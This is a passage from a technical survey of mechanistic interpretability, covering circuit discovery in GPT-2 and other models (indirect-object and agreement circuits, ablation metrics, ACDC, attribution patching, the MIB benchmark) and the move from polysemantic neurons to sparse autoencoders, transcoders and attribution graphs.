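The residual stream is a running total, so each head or MLP block receives the sum of all earlier outputs, apart from a rescaling step. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues used this to describe a transformer as a graph. The nodes are the heads and MLP blocks, with the token vectors at the start and the vocabulary scores at the end. An edge from node *u* to a later node *v* carries *u*'s output to *v*.

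In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) report 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. The model has only 12 layers of 12 heads, but each head has three separate inputs. The "query" comes from the position that receives information and the "keys" from the positions that could supply it, and the match between them sets the attention weights. The "values" are what the head copies. Of the edges, 31,320 lead into heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the final scores.

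A circuit is a subgraph that connects the input to the output. To test one for agreement, Hanna and colleagues run the model on a clean input such as "The keys on the cabinet", but give every edge outside the circuit the value it had on the corrupted input "The key on the cabinet". If $i_{uv}$ is 1 for edges in the circuit and 0 for all others, the input to node *v* is

$$\text{input}_v=\sum_{u\to v}\big(i_{uv}\,z_u+(1-i_{uv})\,z'_u\big)$$

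Here $z_u$ is the output of *u* in the current run and $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted input. If the circuit includes every edge, the computation is an ordinary run on "The keys", and if it includes none, it is a run on "The key". A good circuit has few edges and still favors "are" about as strongly as the full model.

### Indirect objects in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the most studied circuit in a language model. The paper examines how GPT-2 small chooses the next word after beginnings like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The model scores the right name above the other one 99.3% of the time, and the scores differ by 3.56 on average. The difference between the two names' scores equals the difference between their log probabilities, so it is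 the counterpart of the agreement gap.

The team worked backwards from the output with a method they call path patching. It replaces a head's output only along chosen edges, so that the rest of the model still receives the original value. The replacement values came from sentences with three unrelated names, which have no right answer. The researchers first found the heads that directly change the final scores, then the heads that change where those attend, and so on back to the names. In the order in which the model runs them, the steps are:

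1. At "went", *previous-token heads* copy information about the word before, "John".
2. At the second "John", *duplicate-token heads* attend to the first "John", and *induction heads* attend to "went", where the model has just stored that "John" came before. Both signal that the name is a repeat and where it first occurred.
3. At "to", *S-inhibition heads* attend to the second "John" (S stands for subject) and pass the signal on. This changes the queries of the next heads so that they attend less to "John".
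4. Also at "to", *name mover heads* attend mainly to "Mary" and copy the name, which raises its score.
5. *Negative name mover heads* attend to names in the same way but lower their scores. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging protects the model from very confident mistakes.
6. *Backup name mover heads* normally do little of this copying, but take over if the name mover heads are ablated.

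The circuit has 26 heads: three name movers, two negative name movers, four S-inhibition heads, eight backup heads and nine heads in other classes. If each head is counted only at the positions where it matters, the circuit contains 1.1% of the model's combinations of head and position. Ablating everything else leaves the score difference at 87% of the full model's.

The evidence for what each head does is strongest near the output. Given the vector of any name, each name mover head produced that name among its top five words more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. Earlier in the model, changing the position signaled by the duplicate-token and induction heads did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves, while changing the name but not the position did less than 8% as much. This suggests that the model mostly passes along the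 position of the repeated name rather than the name itself.

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads, the score difference surprisingly fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over their role. Four of the eight backup heads had behaved much like name movers even before the ablation, while the rest had other attention patterns. The researchers suspect that GPT-2 learned this redundancy from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

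If the model finds the answer by excluding the repeated name, as the circuit suggests, repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, whereas an extra sentence about John lowered it to 0.4%. The paper acknowledges that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

The explanation covers only attention heads, and the role of the MLP blocks remains unexplained. Wang and colleagues never ablated these blocks when testing the circuit, although the model fails the task when every MLP block after the first is removed.

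### Faithfulness, completeness, necessity and sufficiency

Let *F*(*X*) be the average score difference when the model runs on clean inputs and everything outside *X* is ablated. *M* is the full model, *C* the circuit and ∅ the model with everything ablated. Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness as the gap |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)|, which was 0.46. Later studies mostly use a ratio:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{F(C)-F(\varnothing)}{F(M)-F(\varnothing)}$$

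A value of 1 means that the circuit behaves like the full model, and 0 that it does no better than the fully ablated one. Necessity, on the same scale, is the damage from ablating the circuit and keeping the rest, *M* ∖ *C*:

$$\text{necessity}=\frac{F(M)-F(M\setminus C)}{F(M)-F(\varnothing)}$$

Sufficiency starts from the corrupted input. If $F'$ is the score difference there, and $F'_C$ the difference after patching in the circuit's activations from the clean input, then

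$$\text{sufficiency}=\frac{F'_C-F'}{F(M)-F'}$$

Sufficiency is similar to faithfulness but easier to satisfy. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that clean activations patched into a corrupted run can travel through edges outside the circuit. Corrupting everything outside the circuit blocks those routes.

A circuit can be faithful and sufficient without being necessary. Suppose a model contains two separate circuits that do the same job, and either is enough for the right answer. Each has a faithfulness of 1 and a necessity of 0, and an explanation that mentions only one of them is incomplete. Wang and colleagues therefore also require completeness. For every subset *K* of the circuit, removing *K* should affect the circuit and the full model alike, so that this score stays small:

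$$\text{incompleteness}(K)=\big|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)\big|$$

If *C* is one of the two redundant circuits and *K* is all of *C*, removing *K* leaves nothing of the circuit, but the full model still succeeds using the other one, so the score is large.

The indirect-object circuit passed this test when the team removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst subset, adding one head at a time, they found sets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score difference, so the 26 heads are not the whole mechanism. Faithfulness alone can be a poor guide to completeness. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads had a gap of only 0.1 from the full model, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit, yet it was easier to prove incomplete.

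Another test, called minimality, checks for superfluous parts. For each head *v*, the researchers looked for a set *K* such that removing *v* has a large effect once *K* has been removed, as measured by $|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$. Every head passed, but for some the effect was only about 1% of the original score difference.

### How the ablation changes the score

All these measures depend on the value that replaces an ablated activation. In this invented example, the score of "are" minus the score of "is" equals the sum of the outputs of two heads, *A* and *B*.

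| Input | *A* | *B* | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys… | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| The key… | −2 | 1 | −1 |

The proposed circuit contains only *A*. To test it on "The keys…", a researcher has to choose a value for *B*.

| Value given to *B* | Circuit's score | Score with *A* ablated too | Share of the full score (4) | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Its mean, 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 88% | 80% |
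| Its value on "The key…", 1 | 3 | −1 | 75% | 80% |

Head *B* contributes 1.5 towards "are" whatever the subject is, and only the remaining 0.5 depends on number. Zero ablation removes both parts, so it penalises the circuit for lacking something unrelated to agreement. The other two ablations keep all or most of the constant part. The ratio gives the same result for all three ablations here, but only because this network just adds, and in a real transformer the results can still differ.

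Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation procedure. The studies differed in the replacement value, in whether they ablated nodes or edges, and in whether they ablated all positions or only some. Wang and colleagues, for example, described their circuit in terms of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. When Miller and colleagues varied such choices on three known circuits, the faithfulness scores often changed considerably. They concluded that these scores partly reflect the researcher's method, and that the choice of ablation helps to define the task the circuit has to perform.

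Zero ablation is not always worse than ablation with means or corrupted inputs, though most researchers prefer those methods. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) tested their circuit search on two tiny transformers, each built to run a known program. The search recovered the circuits perfectly with zero ablation but did poorly with corrupted inputs.

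### Pruning edges one by one

Finding the indirect-object circuit took a great deal of manual work. Conmy and colleagues automated the search for edges with an algorithm called ACDC:

1. Choose a set of inputs with corrupted versions, and a threshold τ. Start with the full graph *G* as the candidate circuit *H*.
2. Visit the nodes in order from the output back to the input.
3. For each edge into the current node, replace its value with the one from the corrupted input and run the model.
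4. Measure how much further this moves the predictions from those of the full model:

$$D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H\text{ without the edge})-D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H)$$

5. If the increase is below τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.
6. When no nodes are left, return *H*.

$D_{KL}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

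The team tested ACDC on sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the next two digits should be above 17. ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that other researchers had found by hand, and these edges covered all five of the circuit's component types.

Other results were less reliable. Performance depended heavily on the corrupted inputs, the threshold and the measure of success, and in one case on the order in which ACDC visited the edges. On the indirect-object task, ACDC missed the negative name mover heads unless the threshold was very small. A search that keeps the parts that preserve good performance tends to discard parts that lower it. The hand-made circuits used as the benchmark also probably contain unnecessary edges and lack some important ones.

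ACDC tests each edge once, which takes about one run of the model per edge. The number of runs grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, which makes ACDC impractical for large models. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) mistakenly call this growth exponential in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*.

### Estimating every edge at once

Syed and colleagues replaced the separate runs with an estimate from calculus, edge attribution patching (EAP). For a measure *m*, such as the difference between the scores of "are" and "is", the estimated effect of corrupting the edge from *u* to *v* is

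$$\Delta m\approx(z'_u-z_u)^{\top}\,\nabla_v\,m$$

The first factor is the change in the edge's value, and the second is the gradient, the rate at which *m* changes with the input to *v*. The researcher computes both factors for every edge with one run on the clean input, one run on the corrupted input and one backward pass, then ranks the edges by the size of their estimates and keeps the top ones.

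The estimate assumes that *m* keeps changing at its initial rate, so it can be badly wrong. Suppose an edge carries the value *x* into a part of the model that outputs *x* up to a maximum of 1. If *x* is 3 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, patching lowers the output from 1 to 0. But at 3 the output is flat, so the gradient is zero and EAP gives the edge no importance. EAP also cannot use the divergence that ACDC uses, because that divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so its gradient is zero for every edge.

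Syed and colleagues compared EAP's estimates with the true effects of patching in a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in those effects. EAP still matched the hand-made circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks.

Hanna and colleagues tried to avoid the flat regions by averaging the gradient over a series of inputs between the corrupted and the clean one. Their method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), blends the token vectors *e* of the clean sentence with the vectors *e′* of the corrupted one in *K* steps:

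$$\Delta m\approx(z'_u-z_u)^{\top}\,\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_v\,m\Big(e'+\tfrac{k}{K}(e-e')\Big)$$

They use five steps. If *x* in the example is the network's input, the five points are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the first point and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.2 and the estimate is −0.6. More steps would bring the estimate closer to the true value of −1.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, 2025) introduced relevance patching, which keeps the single backward pass but replaces the gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. That older technique uses fixed rules to divide a network's output among its earlier parts. A common rule for a nonlinear function replaces the slope with the ratio of output to input, as if the function were a straight line through zero. In the example, the ratio is 1/3, and multiplying it by the change of −3 gives exactly −1.

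| Method | Estimate in the example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Patching the edge, as ACDC does | −1 | One run per edge |
| EAP | 0 | Two runs and one backward pass |
| EAP-IG, five steps | −0.6 | Gradients at five points |
| Relevance patching | −1 | Two runs and one backward pass |

The ratio is exact here only because the corrupted value is 0. If that value were 1, patching would change nothing, but the ratio would still give a drop of 0.67. In practice, the ratio can estimate patching effects far better than the gradient does. Rezaei Jafari reports that for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large on indirect objects, relevance patching has a correlation of 0.956 with the true patching effects, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching.

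EAP's weakness was clearest on subject-verb agreement. Hanna and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on 2,000 agreement examples with varied sentence structures. EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. At 100 and 200 edges, they were fragments unconnected to the input, so nothing remained once the team removed the dead ends. EAP had scored the edge from the token vectors to the first MLP block too low, while EAP-IG ranked it highly. No circuit for this task is very faithful without that edge.

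EAP-IG was not the best method on indirect objects, where its circuits levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 while circuits based on actual patching quickly passed 0.8. Syed and colleagues had judged circuits by how many components they shared with a known one. Hanna and colleagues warn against this, because EAP's circuits could be unfaithful even when they shared many nodes with the hand-made ones.

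### Circuit probing

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, looked for circuits inside a single attention or MLP block. The researcher chooses a variable, such as whether the subject is singular or plural. The algorithm learns which of the block's neurons to keep so that the block's output points in one direction for singular subjects and another for plural ones. The model's weights stay fixed, and a penalty on the number of neurons keeps the circuit small. A circuit passes if a very simple classifier can label new sentences after seeing one example output per label, and if ablating the circuit damages the model's behaviour.

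Circuit probing is less prone to false positives than an ordinary probe. Lepori and colleagues trained a small transformer to compute $a^2+b$ modulo 113. The task does not require $b^2$, yet a linear probe recovered it with 100% accuracy. Circuit probing reached 54.9%, where 50% is chance. Ablating the circuit it found for $b^2$ still ruined the model's answers, so damage from ablation is little evidence that a circuit computes a variable unless circuit probing also recovers that variable well above chance.

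For agreement, the team used sentences with one intervening noun, such as "the authors behind the assistants", and compared the model's scores for "is" and "are". They found a circuit in the attention block of layer 6 of GPT-2 small. Ablating it lowered accuracy substantially, including on sentences with two intervening nouns, while ablating random groups of as many neurons did not. After "The surgeons behind the dancer", the intact model ranked "were" above "was". Without the circuit, it ranked both "was" and "is" above "were".

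Lepori and colleagues found no such circuit in the larger GPT-2 Medium. Ablating the candidate circuit from any one block had little effect on performance, with small drops at the attention blocks of layers 7 and 18. They suggest that several blocks may compute the subject's number redundantly. If so, ablating one block at a time would miss the mechanism, just as ablating only the name mover heads would have missed the mechanism for indirect objects.

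A further experiment tested where the models first encode a noun's number. Ablating a circuit in the first MLP block of GPT-2 small, or in the second of GPT-2 Medium, reduced agreement accuracy nearly to chance. This fits Hanna and colleagues' finding that the edge into the first MLP block is essential, although the two studies used different methods.

### A verb-conjugation circuit

*Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (Africa, 2025) applied the approach of Wang and colleagues to GPT-2 small. The prompts were as short as "Alice" (which requires "walks") and "Alice and Bob" (which requires "walk"). The search ranked attention heads by their effect when patched, then went through them one by one, adding each to the circuit if it improved accuracy. For singular names, the search stopped at 12 of the model's 144 heads. It then added more heads for harder prompts.

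| Prompts | Heads | Circuit's accuracy | Full model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular name | 12 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Plural subject | 23 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Negation | 29 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Irregular verb | 97 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| All complications together | 125 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The 12-head circuit is weak evidence of an agreement mechanism. All its prompts have singular subjects, so a circuit that always favoured "walks" regardless of the subject's number would score 100%. Plural subjects would expose this bias, and the enlarged circuit performed close to chance on them. The full model was also unreliable on the singular prompts, with an accuracy of 0.70 in this comparison and 0.63 in another table of the study. The 125-head circuit does better but leaves out only 19 heads, so it does little to locate the mechanism.

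Africa also called some heads "subject anchors" because they attend from the verb to the subject. The subject is usually the first word in these prompts, and Africa notes that such heads may simply attend to the first word of any sentence. The study did not search the MLP blocks, where Lepori and colleagues had found number information that the model needs, so Africa presents the circuit as a partial explanation.

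### Comparing the methods

Studies of circuit-finding methods had used different tasks, ablations and scores, so their results were hard to compare. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built *MIB*, a common benchmark with four tasks: identifying indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. They used four public models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and a fifth they had trained to contain a known circuit.

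So that no method benefits from a convenient choice of circuit size, the benchmark measures faithfulness *f* at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. If $C_k$ is the circuit that contains a proportion *k* of the edges, the main score is the average distance from perfect faithfulness:

$$\text{CMD}=\int_0^1\big|1-f(C_k)\big|\,dk$$

Lower scores are better. A second score, the area under *f* itself, is higher for methods that find components that help performance. For the model with a known circuit, the benchmark reports how often a method ranks an edge from the circuit above one from outside it, so a random ranking would score about 0.5.

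| Method | CMD, indirect objects, GPT-2 small | CMD, indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 | CMD, multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Ranking of known edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Patching each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Attribution patching of whole nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

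EAP-IG did best on average. Methods that select whole nodes did badly, because including a node means including all its outgoing edges. The choice of ablation affected scores here too. On indirect objects in GPT-2 small, EAP scored 0.03 with corrupted inputs and 0.29 with means.

The poor results of exact patching are odd, since EAP and EAP-IG approximate it. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it is so slow, which may explain part of the gap. Like its approximations, exact patching also measures each edge while all the others are intact, which may not predict what happens when thousands of edges are missing at once. For instance, if a backup can replace an edge, patching that edge alone will show little effect.

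A public competition later in 2025 used the same benchmark. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the most effective additions were to combine the rankings of several methods and to filter out components whose contribution was unstable.

MIB has no agreement task, so its rankings of methods may not hold for agreement. Plain EAP came close to EAP-IG on several of MIB's tasks, but on agreement in GPT-2 small it found no usable circuit with fewer than 1,000 edges.

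## 2022 to 2025: from polysemantic neurons to learned features

The circuits in GPT-2 small consist mostly of attention heads and MLP blocks. Knowing that agreement depends on the first MLP block does not explain what the block's 3,072 neurons compute. Single neurons are a smaller unit, and Lakretz and colleagues had found two in an LSTM that stored grammatical number. But most of the transformer neurons that researchers inspected responded to several unrelated kinds of text. By 2023, many researchers had given up on single neurons and were training a second network to find better units, which they called features.

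### Neurons without a single meaning

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, examined a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One of its neurons is what researchers call polysemantic, because it responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

A polysemantic neuron can look simple to someone who reads only the texts that activate it most. The team at the AI company Anthropic therefore divided the range of activations into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. One of the researchers then rated 162 neurons and learned features without knowing which were which. A score above 8 meant the unit was fairly easy to interpret. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater could not form a hypothesis about it.

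A larger study came from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model:

1. GPT-4 reads texts marked with the neuron's activations and writes a short explanation.
2. GPT-4 then receives only the explanation and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token.
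3. The score measures how closely the predictions follow the real activations, with 1 for a perfect match.

The most lenient version of the score used a mix of random texts and the texts that activated the neuron most. Even on this version, only about 1.7% of the neurons scored above 0.7, where a label accounts for roughly half of the variation in activation. OpenAI counted just over 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8 and found most of them uninteresting. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* reports that scores were lower in deeper layers.

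A neuron with a consistent function can still get a low score, because GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did and a short phrase may not capture a complicated function. The score also measures only what activates a neuron, so even a high score doesn't establish what the neuron does. For example, a neuron that responds to full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences.

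In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's neuron labels in two ways. They checked whether a neuron activated on all the texts that mentioned the concept in its label and only those, and they patched its activation to see whether this affected how the model handled the concept. Even the top 0.6% of neurons by GPT-4's own scores had unfaithful labels, and patching them had little or no effect.

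In the 2023 studies, neither people nor GPT-4 could describe most neurons well. The neurons may still have been readable in principle, and in 2026 some researchers argued that the field had abandoned them too early.

### Three features in two dimensions

The most influential explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on artificial data and found that the networks could represent more features than they had dimensions if the features were sparse, meaning that each was rarely active.

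Suppose a network has only two neurons, whose activations may be negative, but needs to represent three features: "plural subject", "inside a quotation" and "Korean text". It can give each feature a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

$$v_1=(1,\,0),\qquad v_2=(-0.5,\,0.87),\qquad v_3=(-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

The activation vector is the sum of the directions of the active features. A later part of the network detects a feature by taking the dot product of the vector with that feature's direction and replacing negative results with zero.

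| Active features | Activations | Products with $v_1,v_2,v_3$ | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Quotation | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Korean | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Plural and quotation | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the network reads it perfectly. When two are active, they interfere and each appears at half strength, and when all three are active they cancel out. If each feature is independently active at one token in a hundred, only 1% of the tokens with any active feature have more than one, so the network can represent a third feature with only rare interference. If each is active half the time, 57% of those tokens have more than one and the arrangement is nearly useless. A space with hundreds of dimensions has room for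 a great many directions that are almost at right angles to each other, so two features interfere much less than they do in a plane.

Both neurons are polysemantic here. The first neuron's activation changes with all three features, and the second's rises for quotations and falls for Korean text. Someone who studied the neurons separately would find no pattern, although the network encodes the features in a simple way.

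Superposition and polysemanticity are still different things, as *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* stresses. Bricken and colleagues show how a neuron can be polysemantic without any superposition. Suppose that one of four contexts, A, B, C or D, occurs at random, that each calls for a different next word, and that the network has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the network predicts A's word perfectly but has to guess among three words otherwise. If it is on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two words. The average prediction losses are

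$$\tfrac34\ln 3\approx0.82\qquad\text{and}\qquad\ln 2\approx0.69$$

The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, so training favours it. Anthropic's team had tried to build transformers without superposition but abandoned the idea for this reason. The alternative was to train an ordinary model and find the feature directions afterwards.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector *x* as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder calculates how active each feature is:

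$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then adds up the active features' directions, which are the columns $v_i$ of the matrix $W_d$:

$$\hat x=W_d\,f(x)+b_d=\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i+b_d$$

Training adjusts the matrices *W* and the constants *b* to minimise the sum of a reconstruction loss and a sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

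The penalty is necessary because a large dictionary allows many descriptions of the same vector. The three directions in the example add up to zero, so the feature activations (1, 0, 0) and (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) both reconstruct the point (1, 0) exactly. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for the first and 0.25 for the second, so training favors the description with one feature. The columns of $W_d$ have a fixed length of 1 because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions long.

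The penalty also causes errors. For the point (1, 0), the total loss is lowest when the first feature's activation is 0.95 rather than 1, because the reduction in the penalty exceeds the small increase in reconstruction error. When two features are active together, an encoder that uses the three directions as its weights gives each feature half its correct activation, as in the table, so the reconstruction is half as long as it should be. More elaborate algorithms can recover such combinations. Bricken and colleagues chose a simple encoder partly because a stronger one might extract features that the model could not access, the same worry that led researchers to prefer simple probes.

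*Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) describes autoencoders trained on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer. It focuses on a dictionary of 4,096 features, eight times the number of neurons. One feature responds to DNA sequences and another to Hebrew. The neuron most correlated with the Hebrew feature had a correlation of only 0.1, and none of the texts that most activated any neuron contained Hebrew. Features also matched better than neurons between two transformers trained from different random starting points, with a median correlation of 0.72 against 0.46.

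A good description of a feature's activity might reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model learned. To test this, Bricken and colleagues trained another autoencoder on a copy of the transformer with shuffled weights. This autoencoder found mainly features for single tokens, and the team could make little sense of the rest. Later tests on other transformers were less reassuring, because automatic interpretability scores were sometimes similar for trained and random networks. Interventions provide stronger evidence. Switching off the DNA feature made the model worse at predicting DNA, and fixing a feature at a high value made the model produce text that matched the feature.

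The dictionary's size affects which features appear. With 512 features, the autoencoder had one for base64, a code that turns files into strings of letters and digits. With 4,096 it had three: one responded mainly to letters, one mainly to digits, and one to strings that encoded ordinary text. One of the larger dictionaries has more than a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an ideal set of features exists and that small dictionaries summarise it. Researchers who explain a model in terms of features therefore partly choose how detailed the explanation is.

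### Agreement circuits made of features

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, first released in 2024, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) built circuits for subject-verb agreement out of such features. They studied Pythia-70M, which has six layers, and Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 26 layers. Each model had a separate autoencoder for the output of almost every attention block, MLP block and layer. Each Gemma autoencoder had 16,384 features.

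The method keeps whatever an autoencoder misses as an error term:

$$x=\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i+b+\varepsilon(x)$$

Replacing *x* with the right-hand side leaves the model's output unchanged because the two sides are equal. Each feature and each error vector ε, at each position in the sentence, can then be a node in the circuit. A node's score is its indirect effect on the choice of verb. For the pair "The girl that the teacher sees" and "The girls that the teacher sees", this is the change in ln(p(have)/p(has)) from patching that node alone.

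There are too many features to patch one by one, so Marks and colleagues estimated the scores from gradients, averaged over ten points between the two activations as in EAP-IG. Using the gradient at a single point underestimated the scores of nodes in the first MLP block and the early residual stream, close to where plain EAP had failed on agreement in GPT-2 small. They averaged each score over many sentence pairs, kept the nodes that scored above a threshold, and scored the edges in a similar way.

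Feature circuits needed about 100 nodes to account for most of Pythia's performance and about 500 for most of Gemma's, averaged over four sentence structures. Neuron circuits needed about 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to account for half of the performance. Raters, most of them machine learning researchers, gave the features in Pythia's agreement circuit an average interpretability rating of 62 out of 100, compared with 30 for the neurons.

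Both comparisons somewhat favour the features. A single error node contains every dimension of its vector, so it can do far more than one neuron. A "neuron" in this study is any coordinate of a block's output or of the residual stream, whereas OpenAI had labelled the hidden units inside the MLP blocks. The faithfulness scores also leave out the first third of each circuit, because early features often respond to particular words that were not in the test sentences.

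To see how the models find the verb form, the team read two smaller circuits for agreement across a relative clause, with 86 nodes for Pythia and 223 for Gemma. Both circuits contain this path:

1. At "girls", features in the early layers detect a plural noun.
2. At "that", other features detect the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase.
3. At "sees", features detect the end of the clause, and attention brings the number of "girls" to this position.
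4. Features in the late layers raise the probability of plural verbs such as "have".

A second, simpler path runs from the number detectors to features that promote the matching verb forms in general, without the boundary detectors.

Gemma also has features that track whether a whole noun phrase is singular or plural. One is active on the words of a phrase whose main noun is plural, but not on a singular phrase inside it. These features resemble the number units in the LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied, although a transformer can also attend to "girls" from later words.

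The team chose thresholds that kept both circuits small enough to label by hand. Each circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.21, so about four fifths of the effect depends on nodes that the team did not label in this case study.

In both models, the circuit for agreement across a relative clause shared more than 85% of its features with the circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". Many of the same features detect both kinds of phrase. The overlap with sentences in which the verb directly follows its subject was smaller, as Finlayson and colleagues had found for neurons. The percentage is less informative for Gemma because the two circuits had different thresholds, 0.073 and 0.5. A higher threshold usually leaves a smaller circuit, and a small circuit can lie almost entirely inside a large one.

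### From autoencoders to attribution graphs

An autoencoder rewrites an activation at one place in the model. To learn how an early feature affects a later one, a researcher still has to trace the effect through MLP neurons, and that effect changes from one input to the next. A transcoder replaces the MLP block itself. It reads the block's input and predicts its output:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e\,x_{\text{in}}+b_e),\qquad \mathcal L=\big\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x_{\text{in}})-(W_d f+b_d)\big\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

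The equations are nearly the same, but the target is now the block's output for *x* instead of *x* itself. The direct connection between features in two transcoders is therefore a fixed number, the dot product of the first feature's output direction and the second feature's input weights. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

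In March 2025, Anthropic applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, using a cross-layer transcoder with about 30 million features. The results appeared in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. For each prompt, the researchers built an attribution graph, which traces part of the route from the prompt to the next word:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its activations and attention weights.
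2. Replace the MLP blocks with the transcoder's features. Add error nodes for the difference, so that the output stays exactly the same.
3. Hold the attention weights and the rescaling steps at their recorded values. The input to each feature *t* is now a plain sum over earlier nodes *s*, with activation $a_s$ and a weight that is fixed for this prompt:

$$\text{input}_t=\sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}+\text{constant}$$

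4. Draw each term $a_s w_{s\to t}$ as an edge, remove the weak nodes and edges, and group similar features by hand.
5. Test the resulting hypothesis by changing features in the original model.

One case was the prompt "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. Anthropic found that mostly the same features for smallness and opposites were active in all three languages. Together they activated features for largeness. Separate features that depended on the prompt's language then helped select "large", "grand" or "大".

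If this account is right, a researcher should be able to change the operation, the word and the language separately. When the team suppressed the features for opposites and activated features for synonyms, the model produced a word meaning "small" in the language of the prompt. Replacing the "small" features with "hot" features led to words for "cold", and replacing the language features changed the language of the answer. These tests are better evidence than the graph alone because the team ran them on the original model and took the replacement features from other prompts. The proportion of features shared between languages was also more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

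The researchers said their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are mostly successes, and even in these the graphs capture only a fraction of the computation. Error nodes have no interpretation, so a path cannot be traced back past one.

Holding the attention weights fixed is a larger limitation for studying grammar. For "The keys to the cabinet", a graph could show that plural information came from "keys" and raised the probability of "are", but not why the attention heads attended to "keys" rather than "cabinet", which is how the model would pick out the subject. For the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, a graph would likewise include the copying of "Mary" but not the S-inhibition heads' role in selecting that name.

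### What the reconstruction leaves out

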